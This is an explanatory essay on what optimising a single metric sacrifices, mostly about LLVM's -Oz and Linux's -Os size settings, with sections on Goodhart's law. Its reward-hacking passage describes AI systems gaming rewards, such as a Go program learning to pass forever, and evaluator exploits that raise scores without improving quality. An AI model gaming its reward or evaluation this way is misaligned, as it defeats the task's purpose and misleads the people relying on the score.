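# What single-metric optimisation sacrifices, from size-only compilers to AI reward functions

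## Metrics, constraints and Goodhart's law

Until 2026, the developers of LLVM, an open-source set of tools for building compilers, described its -Oz setting in the source code as a specialised mode that optimises for code size "at any and all costs". They warned programmers to expect "rather slow, but very small, code".

A compiler translates code written in a language such as C into instructions a processor can run. For almost any piece of code, many different sequences of instructions would work. Some take up little room, while others are larger but run faster or keep enough of the original structure for a programmer to trace a fault. The compiler can deliver only one, so people have to decide which qualities should count. When they choose the -Oz option, they prioritise size and disregard speed. Schools, hospitals and companies that train AI systems also choose among alternatives by a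 single number, so the question of what happens to the qualities left out applies to them too.

Suppose a compiler could produce three versions of a small program that adds up a list of temperature readings. All three give the same total. The sizes and times here are made up.

| Version | Size | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 bytes | 10 milliseconds |
| B | 130 bytes | 6 milliseconds |
| C | 150 bytes | 8 milliseconds |

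Version A handles one reading at a time. Version B handles several at once, which takes more instructions but less time. Version C uses the same method as B but is larger and slower, so there is no reason to choose it if only size and speed matter. A is 30 bytes smaller than B but 4 milliseconds slower, so neither is better on both measures. A and B make up the trade-off frontier, the set of results in which no property can improve without another getting worse.

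An objective is the number that an optimiser minimises or maximises. A is the better version if the objective is size, and B is better if it is running time. A hard constraint is a condition that every accepted result must meet, even if meeting it makes the objective worse. Optimising for size at "any and all costs" still kept one hard constraint, that the compiled program must behave as the programmer's code defines. Without it, the smallest output would be an empty file. Constraints can also protect speed. A limit of 7 milliseconds on running time rules out A and leaves B as the smallest version.

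An unmeasured property is anything people value that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. The name can mislead a little, because the property may be easy to measure. Anyone with a stopwatch could time version A, but its speed is unmeasured for the purposes of the search if it has no bearing on which version wins. An unmeasured property need not suffer. Short programs are often fast as well, but any speed gained this way is luck, and a version one byte shorter wins even if it runs for an hour. The choice of what to count also determines which versions look worthless. If C were the only version a programmer could follow step by step while looking for a bug, it would belong on the frontier, but a search on size and speed would discard it without anyone noticing the loss.

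Most of LLVM's settings limit how much of one property can be given up to improve another. In *OptimizationLevel.h*, the file that defines the settings, the developers ask that optimisations at -O2, the level they expect to suit most users, "pay for themselves", meaning that a change that makes a program 5% larger should also make it 5% faster. Moving from A to B meets that standard, because the program grows by 30% but takes 40% less time. The developers described -Os, the gentler of the two size settings, as the same rule with size and time swapped. Moving from B back to A fails that rule, because the program shrinks by 23% but takes 67% longer. Under -Oz, the other size setting, there was no limit on how much speed could be given up to make a program smaller, so A wins.

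People can measure code size directly, but many goals have no such number, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a medical case in which two researchers searched patients' records for signs of a future stroke. A colonoscopy, an accidental injury and a benign breast lump were among the best predictors. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received a billing code for a stroke, rather than who had actually had one, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use health care a lot.

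A proxy may work well until people start to select on it. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches or selects for a high score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) measure it by the share of candidates kept, so keeping the best hundredth is stronger pressure than keeping the best half. They prove that the damage depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Checking the proxy on ordinary cases gives limited assurance, because a positive correlation between proxy and goal in some reference population does not establish that whatever maximises the proxy also maximises the goal (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, 2026).

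### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart met this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation increasingly adopted a measure of the money supply as an intermediate target. Each country chose the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reprint of his encyclopedia entry, that the oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

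Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observations. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form that most people know in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She argued that the more people expect every student to earn an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that grade about a particular student.

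Goodhart's sentence concerns a relationship between two quantities and claims only a tendency. Strathern's is more sweeping and leaves out the second quantity, which may be one reason people now apply the law to so many different failures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain that the term has become ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect more strictly, as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

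The regressional variant requires only noise. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error, then picking the highest values of M also picks large errors. Suppose an employer hires by a test on which luck and ability contribute equally to the spread of scores. Candidates who score 20 points above average will typically be only about 10 points above average in ability. High scorers are still likely to be more able than low scorers, so the employer doesn't choose badly but does overestimate its recruits, as it would with any inexact test.

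Extremal Goodhart occurs when conditions move outside the range in which a metric tracked its target. A gauge that under-reads in winds beyond its design limit is a poor guide to damage in the worst storms, even if its readings matched the damage in ordinary weather. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where hard training against an automatic evaluator moves a model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

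In the causal variant, people change the system by acting on the measure. If a company builds windmills wherever its wind map shows strong wind, the windmills will alter the wind. Enough of them in one place will make the map inaccurate, even if it was accurate before they were built.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras to collect it and left more cobras than before.

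Goodhart himself has studied the adversarial case. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who uses honest data to build a formula for predicting, say, how good a credit risk each person is, and then publishes it. Later applicants can alter what they report, at a cost. Other things being equal, they alter the most heavily weighted items most, so the formula's predictions come out too high. If the statistician knows those costs, she can work out the manipulation in advance and correct for it. The predictions recover, but applicants still bear the cost of manipulation that no longer benefits them. A proxy can therefore remain useful even when people try to game it. This fits the caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt the goal.

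### Chosen trade-offs, proxy breakdown and exploited measurement

Suppose several people ask a compiler for the smallest version of the temperature program. One of them has a device with 110 bytes of free memory. She gets version A, which fits, and accepts the extra 4 milliseconds. This is a chosen trade-off because the metric matches what she wants.

Her colleague cares about speed, but he cannot time programs on the machine that will run them, so he asks for small code because small programs are often fast. He also gets version A, the slowest of the three. The 100 bytes are real, but he was using size as a proxy for speed, and it stopped tracking speed, which is called proxy breakdown.

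Somebody else wants small code but measures it with a tool that counts only the program's main file. An automatic search finds a version with 20 bytes in that file and 120 in a second file. The recorded size is a fifth of version A's, but the program takes up more memory than version A. This is exploited measurement, where the score improves but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

The three cases need quite different remedies. The owner of the small device needs none, or at most a time limit if she regrets the lost speed. Her colleague needs a better proxy, since a more accurate byte count would not help him. The person with the faulty tool needs an accurate count.

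Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart failure requires a goal and a proxy that can diverge, so only proxy breakdown and exploited measurement qualify. When size is the goal, the loss of speed is real, but it isn't a Goodhart failure because size is not standing in for anything else. With the uncounted file, the size that the tool reported was a proxy for the true size, and the search made the two diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which they class as metric manipulation.

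AI researchers call much of this reward hacking. They often train a system by reward, a score for what it does, and reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Thomas and Uminsky recount an attempt to reproduce AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, in which the computer player learned to pass for ever if passing was allowed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which reward behaviour that obeys the scoring rules but misses the goal, from training environments with bugs or omissions that let a system bypass the task, though the boundary between them is fuzzy. Reward hacking does not require the system to intend any harm. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats it as a property of the evaluator that produces the score.

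Writers disagree about whether reward hacking has to lower quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reserves the term for optimisation that raises the proxy while degrading the true objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising score alongside worsening performance on an independent assessment as a warning sign but not a full definition, since an exploit can raise the score without changing quality. This broader view seems right. If the second file had held 80 bytes, the program would have been no larger than version A, but the reading of 20 bytes would still have been false.

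Some people use Goodhart's name more loosely still, for any loss that follows from the pursuit of one number. Thomas and Uminsky draw on a study of England's health service in the 2000s, in which gaming includes hitting a target while important but unmeasured performance suffers. To meet targets for emergency department waiting times, some hospitals put stretchers in hallways and called them "beds". Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Other hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to bring extra staff into the emergency room. This didn't exploit the measurement as relabelling stretchers did, since emergency patients presumably were seen sooner, but it harmed patients waiting for surgery, whom the target didn't cover. It would be odd to call only the relabelling a Goodhart failure.

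*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, also counts under-investment in unmeasured quality as one mechanism of reward hacking. Braganza (2019) argues in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* that the parts of a goal that are easiest to quantify are the most likely to end up in the proxy. The damage therefore falls on the parts that are hard to quantify, where it is likely to go unnoticed.

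The looser usage correctly counts the hospitals' cancelled operations as a Goodhart failure, but the strict definition arguably covers them already as a plain case of proxy breakdown. The health service presumably wanted healthy patients, and waiting times were only one sign of how well a hospital looked after them. The looser usage is wrong when someone has weighed the loss and accepted it. If every sacrifice is a Goodhart failure, the term doesn't distinguish the woman with the small device from her colleague, who asked for small code but wanted speed. The two wanted different things, but inspecting the program would not reveal this because both received version A.

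## LLVM's smallest-code setting, -Oz

LLVM builds only one finished version of a program, rather than building several, like the three temperature programs, and keeping the smallest. It runs the program through a long series of optimisation passes, each of which rewrites it while keeping its defined behaviour. Most of the passes work on the intermediate representation (IR), the form in which a compiler holds a program between source code and machine code. The -Oz setting changes what the passes do. The result is usually small, but LLVM never checks whether a smaller version was possible.

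### From the command line to the passes

-O2 and -O3 optimise for speed. At -O2, extra code has to bring enough speed to justify its size, and compile time may not grow out of proportion to the size of the program. At -O3, LLVM's developers accept any optimisation that speeds up a diverse set of test programs on balance, even if some of those programs grow and get no faster. -Os and -Oz put size first, but only -Os limited the loss of speed, and the developers recommended -Oz mainly for programs with an absolute limit on size.

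*Optimization for size* (Olesen, 2011), a message to LLVM's developers, already distinguished between the two size settings. It described -Os as not very different from -O2, with less inlining and a few other optimisations switched off. -Oz was supposed to minimise size regardless of other effects, as -Os did in GCC, an older compiler, so -Os was milder in LLVM than in GCC. In 2011 the part of LLVM that produces machine code did not yet support -Oz.

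A programmer usually picks one setting for a whole file, but many passes work on one function at a time. Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, therefore attaches the choice to each function as an attribute, a label that later passes can read. -Os adds the label optsize, and passes then keep the function small unless that would slow it down much. -Oz adds minsize, and passes then make the function as small as possible even if it runs more slowly. LLVM's *attr minsize*, an automatic test of Clang, checks that every function gets the minsize label at -Oz. Programmers can also add the label to a single function by hand. Olesen explained that labels allow code built with -Os and code built with -O3 to be combined when LLVM optimises a whole program at the end.

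For years the choice also reached the passes by a second route. LLVM kept two numbers for the whole compilation, one for speed and one for size, so -O1 was (1, 0) and -Oz was (2, 2). Eubanks (2021), in *[RFC] Removing optimization size level from LLVM and relying on minsize/optsize*, explained that the size number switched some passes on or off and helped set the limits on inlining. The two routes could conflict. LLVM's *inline-optsize.ll*, another automatic test, has a function labelled optsize that calls a small helper. To pass the 2025 version of the test, LLVM had to copy the helper into the function at -O2 and -Os but not at -Oz, although the label was the same each time.

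Eubanks proposed to drop the size number and rely on the labels, and the developers did so in 2026, one pass at a time. Popov (2026), in *[Passes][FuncSpec] Move optsize/minsize handling into pass*, changed function specialisation, which makes an extra copy of a function tailored to one particular argument. The pass now checks the function's own label to determine whether it may make the copy. On 21 April Eubanks (2026), in *[Passes] Remove Os and Oz optimization pipelines*, approved removing the separate sequences of passes for the two size settings. By July, when Engelke (2026), in *[Passes] Replace OptimizationLevel with an enum*, simplified what remained, the source file listed only the levels O0 to O3, and the promise to reduce size "at any and all costs" had gone.

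Programmers can still ask for -Oz, which in today's LLVM amounts to -O2 with a minsize attribute on every function. The title of a Russian forum thread, *В LLVM 23 удалены опции оптимизации Os и Oz*, announces that LLVM 23 has removed -Os and -Oz, but the developers' explanation quoted there only tells people to use O2 with the optsize or minsize attribute. One reply points out that Clang's options have changed only internally. Flang, LLVM's Fortran compiler, also runs -Os and -Oz at optimisation level 2, which Prabhu (2025), in *[flang][Driver] Enable -Os and -Oz in flang*, describes as a deliberate copy of Clang's approach.

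### Inlining

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body, so the program no longer has to jump to the function and back. The compiler can often simplify the copy to suit the values passed in that call. However, copies take up room, so LLVM estimates how much code inlining each call would add and inlines the call only if the estimate falls below a threshold.

LLVM's *InlineCost.h File Reference* lists the current inlining thresholds as 250 for -O3, 50 for functions labelled optsize and 5 for functions labelled minsize. The thresholds are in units of estimated cost, not bytes. The estimate accounts for the instructions that inlining removes along with the call, so a threshold of 5 allows little more than functions about as small as the call itself. Since a 2026 change, LLVM's *[Passes][Inliner] Handle optsize/minsize via attributes only*, only the labels trigger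 the two lower limits.

Suppose a program uses a function with a 12-byte body in ten places. Inlining it everywhere takes 120 bytes. If a call takes 5 bytes and a return takes 1, keeping one copy and calling it from all ten places takes 50 + 12 + 1 = 63 bytes. That saves 57 bytes, but the program has to execute a call and a return every time it uses the function.

More generally, a function body of *b* bytes used in *n* places takes *nb* bytes if inlined and 5*n* + *b* + 1 bytes if called. Calling takes fewer bytes when *n*(*b* − 5) is greater than *b* + 1. This is true of the 12-byte function once it has two uses, while a 6-byte function needs eight. A function of 5 bytes or less always takes fewer bytes inlined, which is why even -Oz inlines some calls.

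The size calculation counts the places where the program calls the function, but speed depends on how often each call runs. If one of the ten calls is in a loop that runs a billion times, the program makes a billion extra calls and returns to save those 57 bytes. If all ten calls run only once, at startup, the slowdown won't be noticeable.

The sums also depend on every inlined copy staying at 12 bytes. Suppose the function converts a temperature to a unit specified by the caller, and all ten calls specify Celsius. The compiler can then delete the code for the other units from every copy. If that leaves 4 bytes per copy, the ten copies take 40 bytes, and inlining produces the smaller program as well as the faster one.

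Something like this seems to happen in practice. Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, compiled the open-source version of Android with different thresholds. Moynault (2023), in *Tracking code size variations between LLVM releases*, reports that a custom threshold made the code more than 3% smaller than plain -Oz did. Some of the project's object files, the pieces of machine code that a linker later joins into a program, were at least twice as large at -Oz as at -O2. He attributes this to the lower threshold but adds that Linaro had yet to analyse it. The threshold is itself a proxy for size, and in those files it stopped tracking size, so choosing -Oz gave up speed and still produced larger code.

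### Loops and individual instructions

Several optimisations make loops faster by making their code longer. Unrolling repeats the body of a loop so that each round does the work of several. A loop over 1,000 temperature readings normally checks 1,000 times whether it has finished. Unrolled four times, it needs 250 checks, but its body is about four times as large.

Vectorisation uses instructions that handle several values at once, as version B of the temperature program did. If the processor can add four readings at once, the number of additions also falls to about a quarter. With 1,003 readings, three are left over, so the compiler typically has to include an ordinary loop to handle them. Size settings limit both optimisations. Texas Instruments' *Optimization Options*, the manual for a Clang-based compiler for Arm microcontrollers, describes -Oz as -Os with outlining added and loop vectorisation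 removed.

Loop rotation involves a smaller trade-off between size and speed. A loop normally has its test at the top, and the program jumps back to it after each iteration. Rotation puts one copy of the test before the loop and another at the bottom, which can save a jump per iteration. Popov (2026), in *[Passes][LoopRotate] Move minsize handling fully into pass*, made the minsize label the only thing that stops LLVM from duplicating the test by default. A function labelled optsize still gets the second copy.

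Other savings come from the choice of instructions. Texas Instruments gives the example of a function that sets a 24-byte record to zero. At -O3, the company's compiler writes six store instructions, each clearing 4 bytes. At -Os and -Oz, it allows at most four stores for this, so it calls a library routine instead. On the processor in the example, a call takes 4 bytes and the other instructions take 2 bytes each, so the function's instructions shrink from 18 bytes to 12, but the program now has to save and restore registers, jump to the routine and return. The company's manual also describes how to raise the limit to six stores, which brings back the longer and presumably faster version at -Oz.

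Sometimes the same step can be encoded in fewer bytes. On the x86 processors in most PCs, the usual instruction for putting the number 1 into a register takes 5 bytes. Under minsize, LLVM can instead push the number onto the stack, an area of working memory, and pop it into the register. These two instructions take 3 bytes in total, but they write the number to memory and read it back. LLVM may also keep a division instruction that it would otherwise replace with longer, faster arithmetic, a choice that matters for encryption.

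On two of its processors, Texas Instruments' compiler normally starts loops at addresses divisible by 16, which can require padding before them. At -Os and -Oz, it omits this padding to reduce code size.

### Outlining

Outlining is the reverse of inlining. The compiler finds a sequence of instructions that occurs in several places, moves it into a new function and puts a call in each place. The arithmetic is the same as for the 12-byte function. The program is again slower, because it executes a call and a return each time it reaches one of those places.

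*Optimistic Global Function Merger* (Lee, Ren and Hoag, 2023) describes how Meta uses this on iPhone apps. Compilers often produce the same short instruction sequences, and many of the repeats become visible only when the program is close to machine code. LLVM's main outliner therefore works late, after the compiler has assigned values to registers. The function it creates can use those registers directly and usually needs no parameters, so calling it takes few instructions.

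The standard outliner looks for repeated code within one module, a part of the program that LLVM compiles separately. It made the programs that Lee and colleagues tested 6% to 10% smaller. Their global version also uses the repeats found in one module to outline matching code in others. It generates machine code twice. The first round outlines within each module and records short fingerprints of the sequences it found. The second compares every module with the combined record and outlines any match, even a sequence that occurs only once in that module. Outlining a single occurrence makes the module larger, but it can save space overall when the linker, which joins the modules, finds identical outlined functions and keeps one copy. Global outlining made the iPhone apps 17.3% smaller on average.

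Outlining can fail to save space in other compilers too. Texas Instruments offers a cautious form, which it guarantees to apply only when the code shrinks, and a more aggressive form that shares sequences between functions. If the finished program includes only one of the functions that shared a sequence, it contains both the outlined code and the instructions needed to call it, with no saving in size.

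Lee and colleagues also merge whole functions that differ only in constants, such as the address of another function that they call. This saves up to another 3.5%, but it makes crashes harder to trace, which measurements of speed and size don't show. Debugging information survives for only one of the original functions, so a crash report can name a function that the program never called. Developers at Meta can consult a list of merged functions to see which others it could have been. Lee and colleagues consider a way to preserve more of this information, but it takes extra bytes, so it may be worthwhile only in critical parts of an app.

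Newer methods find repetition that outlining misses. *Idempotent Slices with Applications to Code-Size Reduction* (de Azevedo, de Sa and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to merge repeated computations even when other instructions separate their steps. The method was tested on the 2,007 programs of LLVM's test suite after Clang 17 had compiled them with -Os. It made only 29 of them smaller, by an average of 7.24%. In the best case it saved 12.49%, while an outliner that works on LLVM's IR saved 0.94%. These gains suggest that -Os can leave a good deal of removable repetition in some programs.

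### Measured gains and losses

*POSET-RL* (Jain, Andaluri and colleagues, 2022) compared -Oz with -O3 on programs from SPEC CPU, a standard collection for testing processors and compilers. On average, the -Oz versions took 10% longer to run and were about 3.5% smaller.

Under the rule for -Os, code that is 3.5% smaller should run about 3.5% slower, but here the slowdown was nearly three times that. Part of the gap arises because the comparison starts from -O3, which optimises for speed more aggressively than -O2. SPEC CPU programs also keep the processor busy, so extra instructions clearly lengthen the running time. The compiler was LLVM 10, from 2020, and the developers have since changed many passes and how those passes receive the size setting. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that -Oz slows programs than of how much it would slow any particular program today.

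Lee and colleagues measured how much global outlining and merging slow programs compared with ordinary -Oz builds. They ran three CPU-intensive SPEC programs five times each. The table gives performance as a share of the -Oz baseline, so lower numbers mean slower programs.

| Program | Global outlining | Global outlining and merging |
|---|---|---|
| gcc, a C compiler | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| omnetpp, a network simulator | 96.1% | 96.3% |
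| xalancbmk, a converter of XML documents | 77.2% | 77.8% |

The conversion program lost about 23% of its performance to outlining, while the C compiler lost about 1%. Repeated runs of the same program varied by only about one percentage point, so chance can't explain the difference. The outlined sequences were probably in the most frequently executed code of the conversion program but not of the C compiler, though the paper does not trace this. If performance here means speed, outlining made the conversion program take about 30% longer, on top of any slowdown -Oz had already caused.

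Merging slowed the C compiler by a further 5.8 points but barely changed the speed of the other two, which if anything ran slightly faster. Lee and colleagues suggest that gathering scattered code in one place may have helped the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used code.

Every day, Linaro compiled SPEC programs for Arm processors at -Oz with the latest LLVM and recorded the size of the code, but not how fast it ran. Moynault explains that performance does not really matter when the goal is the smallest possible code, and that skipping it makes the job much easier because nobody has to run the programs. Linaro measured performance in other work, and he mentions that it might later add speed to the daily tracking.

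His reasoning is consistent with the stated purpose of -Oz. But a change that saved 0.2% of the code and made every program 20% slower would have appeared on the chart as an improvement. Someone who accepts slower code to fit a memory limit may still care how much slower it becomes, which the chart did not show.

Average code size fell by only about 1% from LLVM 12 to the latest release in 2023. It appeared to rise between LLVM 14 and 15, mainly because Clang had started to build programs by default in a form that can run from any address in memory, which added about 0.6%. When Moynault held such defaults constant, the rise disappeared. The averages also obscured changes in individual programs. About 40 changes to LLVM altered the size of at least one program by more than 1%, while fewer than ten altered the average by more than 0.1%.

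Recent figures for speed are harder to find. When a reviewer of *[flang][Driver] Enable -Os and -Oz in flang* asked in October 2025 how the new Fortran settings affected size and performance, the developer had not measured either. The reviewer expected inlining and the copying of loops to affect size most.

### When small code is worth the loss

A 65-kilobyte program doesn't fit on a device with 64 kilobytes of program memory. The maker can buy a larger memory chip, drop a feature or shrink the code. Moynault notes that memory can be a significant part of the cost of such devices, so smaller code can make them cheaper or leave room for more features. When size is a firm limit, a 10% loss of speed may be easy to accept.

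Phone apps have softer size limits. According to Lee and colleagues, Apple's App Store strongly discourages people from downloading large apps over a mobile connection. Someone without Wi-Fi may therefore miss an update, including one that fixes a security flaw. Companies have also found that people use smaller apps more.

Many of these apps also lose little speed, because they spend most of their time waiting for the network, storage or the user. Suppose an app takes a second to open a page and the processor is busy for 50 milliseconds of it. If the code runs 10% longer, the page takes 5 milliseconds more to open, an increase of half a percent. Lee and colleagues report that aggressive size optimisation generally does not slow down apps of this kind.

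Scrolling and sending messages are exceptions within the same apps because they keep the processor busy, so Meta uses profile-guided optimisation for them. Developers record which functions run often in actual use, and the compiler outlines and merges only those that rarely run. Lee and colleagues advise against using their methods without such a profile where speed is critical, as on servers.

Compiling only the less-used code for size can keep nearly all of the space saving and avoid most of the slowdown. Suppose 5% of a program's code accounts for 90% of its running time, and the developers compile that part for speed and the rest for size. If the size settings make code 3.5% smaller but increase its running time by 10%, the whole program becomes about 3.3% smaller and takes only 1% longer to run.

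The profile protects speed only for the uses it recorded. A customer may constantly run a function that was rarely called during recording, and the compiler will shrink that function along with other rarely called code. This risk is much narrower than slowing everything down, and developers can reduce it by recording more kinds of use.

### Why the loss stays moderate

The measured slowdowns from -Oz are noticeable but not ruinous, even though the setting has no limit on how much speed it can give up. This is partly because every pass must preserve the program's behaviour. A pass can't save bytes by removing a calculation that affects the result, or a test that the programmer added to catch bad data. It has to find a shorter way of doing the same work, and most of these are only somewhat slower.

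Many passes also make code both smaller and faster. They delete code that can never run, compute a repeated expression once, or work out a fixed value in advance. A programmer who wanted the fastest code would keep nearly all of them. Jain and colleagues found that -Oz in LLVM 10 used the same individual passes as -O2, but changed their order, how often they ran and sometimes their parameters. The -Oz sequence had 90 steps, drawn from 54 different passes. It even included inlining, unrolling and loop vectorisation, though the size setting can restrict a pass so much that it does little.

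-Oz also applies little optimisation pressure. It follows fixed rules that people wrote in advance rather than searching through thousands of candidates for the smallest. In experiments on Android, Linaro found combinations of options that made the code about 6% smaller than -Oz did, and Jain and colleagues found that a learned order of passes could also produce smaller code. LLVM's developers once described -Oz as reducing size whatever the effect on speed, but its rules allow only a few ways to trade speed for size, such as an extra call or a loop that handles one reading at a time.

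## Small code as a stand-in for fast code in Linux

People who choose -Oz usually accept slower code, but Linux developers favoured small code for years because they expected it to be faster. They built the kernel, the core of the operating system, with GCC's -Os setting by default. That setting put size first as firmly as -Oz was meant to in LLVM, so they were using size as a proxy for speed.

### Why smaller code can run faster

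A processor must fetch an instruction before executing it. If the instruction is in the instruction cache, which holds recently used code, execution continues at once. If not, the processor has a cache miss and may have to wait for the code from a larger, slower cache or from main memory. Smaller code takes up less of the cache, so it should cause fewer misses.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on its kernel, set out the argument in a post to the kernel's mailing list, *gcc -O2 vs gcc -Os performance* (Torvalds, 2003). He treats running time as the time spent loading the code plus the time spent executing it. The compiler option -Os is meant to reduce the first, and -O2 the second. In an MP3 encoder, a small loop runs so many times that loading time hardly matters, so he recommends -O2. A program with windows and menus runs much of its code only a few times, so he expects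 -Os to be faster.

He placed the kernel nearer the second kind because other programs fill the cache with their own code between calls to the kernel, and the kernel's loops usually run only a few times. Looking up a file, for example, may take three passes through a loop, one for each part of its path. In a later discussion, Torvalds (2011), in *PATCH][RFC][resend] CC_OPTIMIZE_FOR_SIZE should default to N*, offered a rule of thumb that 10% larger code probably causes 10% more instruction-cache misses.

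Suppose a kernel operation takes 100 microseconds, with 20 spent waiting for code and 80 executing it. By this rule, making the code 10% smaller saves about 2 microseconds of waiting. The smaller code is faster overall if it slows execution by less than 2 microseconds, or 2.5%. If waiting took up only 1 microsecond of the 100, a slowdown of just over 0.1% would cancel the gain.

At first, smaller code did seem to be faster. In December 2005, Torvalds, in *[PATCH] Expose "Optimize for size" option for everybody*, offered the setting to all users, remarking that "smaller code is almost always faster". His own kernel had shrunk by about 10%, and it seemed fairly uniformly faster on lmbench, a set of small tests of operating-system tasks. He gave no speed figures and warned that other people's results might differ.

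The option soon caused trouble on one family of processors. In *Move size optimization option outside of EMBEDDED menu, mark it EXPERIMENTAL*, Torvalds disabled it there but left it on by default elsewhere. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, two widely used versions of Linux, had already been building their kernels for size for a long time. Molnar removed the experimental label in 2008 with *make CC_OPTIMIZE_FOR_SIZE non-experimental*, pointing out that many distributions used the setting by default.

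### Measurements against the default

An Intel engineer soon challenged the default. Ma (2009), in *[PATCH RFC] [X86] Compile Option Os versus O2 on latest x86 platform*, argued that new processors were better at fetching code in advance, and that the code the kernel ran was far too big for the fastest cache under either setting. The kernel took up 12 megabytes with -Os and 14 with -O2. In Ma's first results, -O2 did better on six of eleven benchmarks, including a 5.5% improvement in the time needed to compile a kernel. Ingo Molnar, a senior kernel developer, doubted this figure because compiling spends only about a quarter of its time in the kernel, so the kernel would have had to become more than a fifth faster.

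When Ma repeated three of the tests, two of the differences disappeared, including the one for compiling. The third test, a chat-server benchmark called volano, still took 8% longer with -Os. Molnar accepted this result but suspected GCC might have handled one or two functions badly.

The argument resumed in March 2011, after another developer proposed turning the size option off by default. Torvalds asked people not to cite benchmarks that run the same code a million times, since the code then stays in the cache and the benefit of small code disappears. Andi Kleen replied in the same thread that -Os had done measurably worse in large database benchmarks the year before, but he gave no numbers.

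Molnar ran hackbench, which creates 3,000 tasks that send one another data. It moves enough data to disturb the caches constantly, although he considered it closer to a small artificial test than to real use. He averaged 100 runs with each kernel.

| | -Os | -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8.8 million bytes | 10.3 million bytes |
| Instructions executed | 2.95 billion | 2.51 billion |
| Mispredicted branches | 31.5 million | 38.7 million |
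| Processor cycles | 6.76 billion | 6.06 billion |
| Running time | 164 milliseconds | 148 milliseconds |

The -Os kernel was 14% smaller but took 11% longer because the processor had to execute 17.5% more instructions. The processor completed about 5% more instructions per cycle with the smaller code, which could reflect fewer cache misses, fewer wrongly predicted branches or easier instructions, but this only partly offset the increase.

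Molnar concluded that -Os would be faster only where the extra size of the -O2 kernel slowed the work by more than about 11%. That is a high threshold, because the -O2 kernel was only 17% larger. By Torvalds's rule of thumb it should have about 17% more cache misses, so waiting for code would have to take up roughly two-thirds of the running time for -Os to make up an 11% loss. Molnar didn't rule this out, because realistic workloads with many cache misses were hard to measure precisely. The thread ends with his suggestion to add a kernel routine that would deliberately flush the cache at every call.

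### The 20-byte copy

On 22 May 2011, Torvalds removed the line that turned the size option on by default. In the commit message explaining the change, *Give up on pushing CC_OPTIMIZE_FOR_SIZE*, he maintained that cache misses slowed code significantly but concluded that -Os was not the solution. GCC missed some obvious ways to save space with or without -Os, and with it GCC sometimes made choices that were bad even when cache misses were common.

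His example was copying 20 bytes in memory. Because the length is fixed, the compiler can write the copy directly into the program. On a 64-bit x86 processor, it can load the first 8 bytes into a register and store them at the destination, then do the same with the next 8 and the last 4. These three loads and three stores typically take about 20 bytes of code.

GCC at -Os used "rep movsl" instead. The movsl instruction copies 4 bytes from the address in one register to the address in another, then advances both addresses by 4. The rep prefix repeats the instruction the number of times given in a third register, which GCC sets to 5 to copy 20 bytes. If the two addresses are already in their registers, setting the count takes 5 bytes of code and rep movsl takes 2, which is 13 bytes shorter in total than the plain loads and stores.

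Guzik, in *[PATCH v2] x86*, explained in 2025 that most processors take a while to start a rep instruction. This delay is small compared with the time needed to copy several thousand bytes, but it can easily exceed the time needed to copy 20.

The potential benefit is also small. Processors usually load code into the cache in blocks of 64 bytes, so saving 13 bytes prevents one miss at most and often none. Torvalds judged that rep movsl took longer than a miss in the first-level cache, the smallest and fastest. By that estimate, the smaller code is slower even when it prevents such a miss. If the copy runs again while its code is still in the cache, the processor repeats the startup delay and avoids no miss. Torvalds didn't include measurements of either delay. He hoped that processors would improve and that he could one day restore the default.

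The option's help text continued to recommend -Os until late 2012, when Smelkov corrected it in *Tell the world we gave up on pushing CC_OPTIMIZE_FOR_SIZE*. The correction lists three faults in -Os: slow rep copies, slow division instructions and disregard for branch predictions. The last one undermines the cache argument. Kernel programmers can mark a branch as unlikely, such as error handling, so that the compiler can place it away from the code that usually runs, but GCC ignored these marks at -Os.

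Suppose -O2 turns a function into 128 bytes of common code and 64 bytes of error handling stored elsewhere. A normal run loads two 64-byte blocks into the cache. If -Os shrinks the whole function to 160 bytes but leaves the error handling in the middle, a normal run may load three. The function is 32 bytes smaller but can take up more of the cache, because it is loaded in whole blocks, including any error handling that shares a block with the code that runs.

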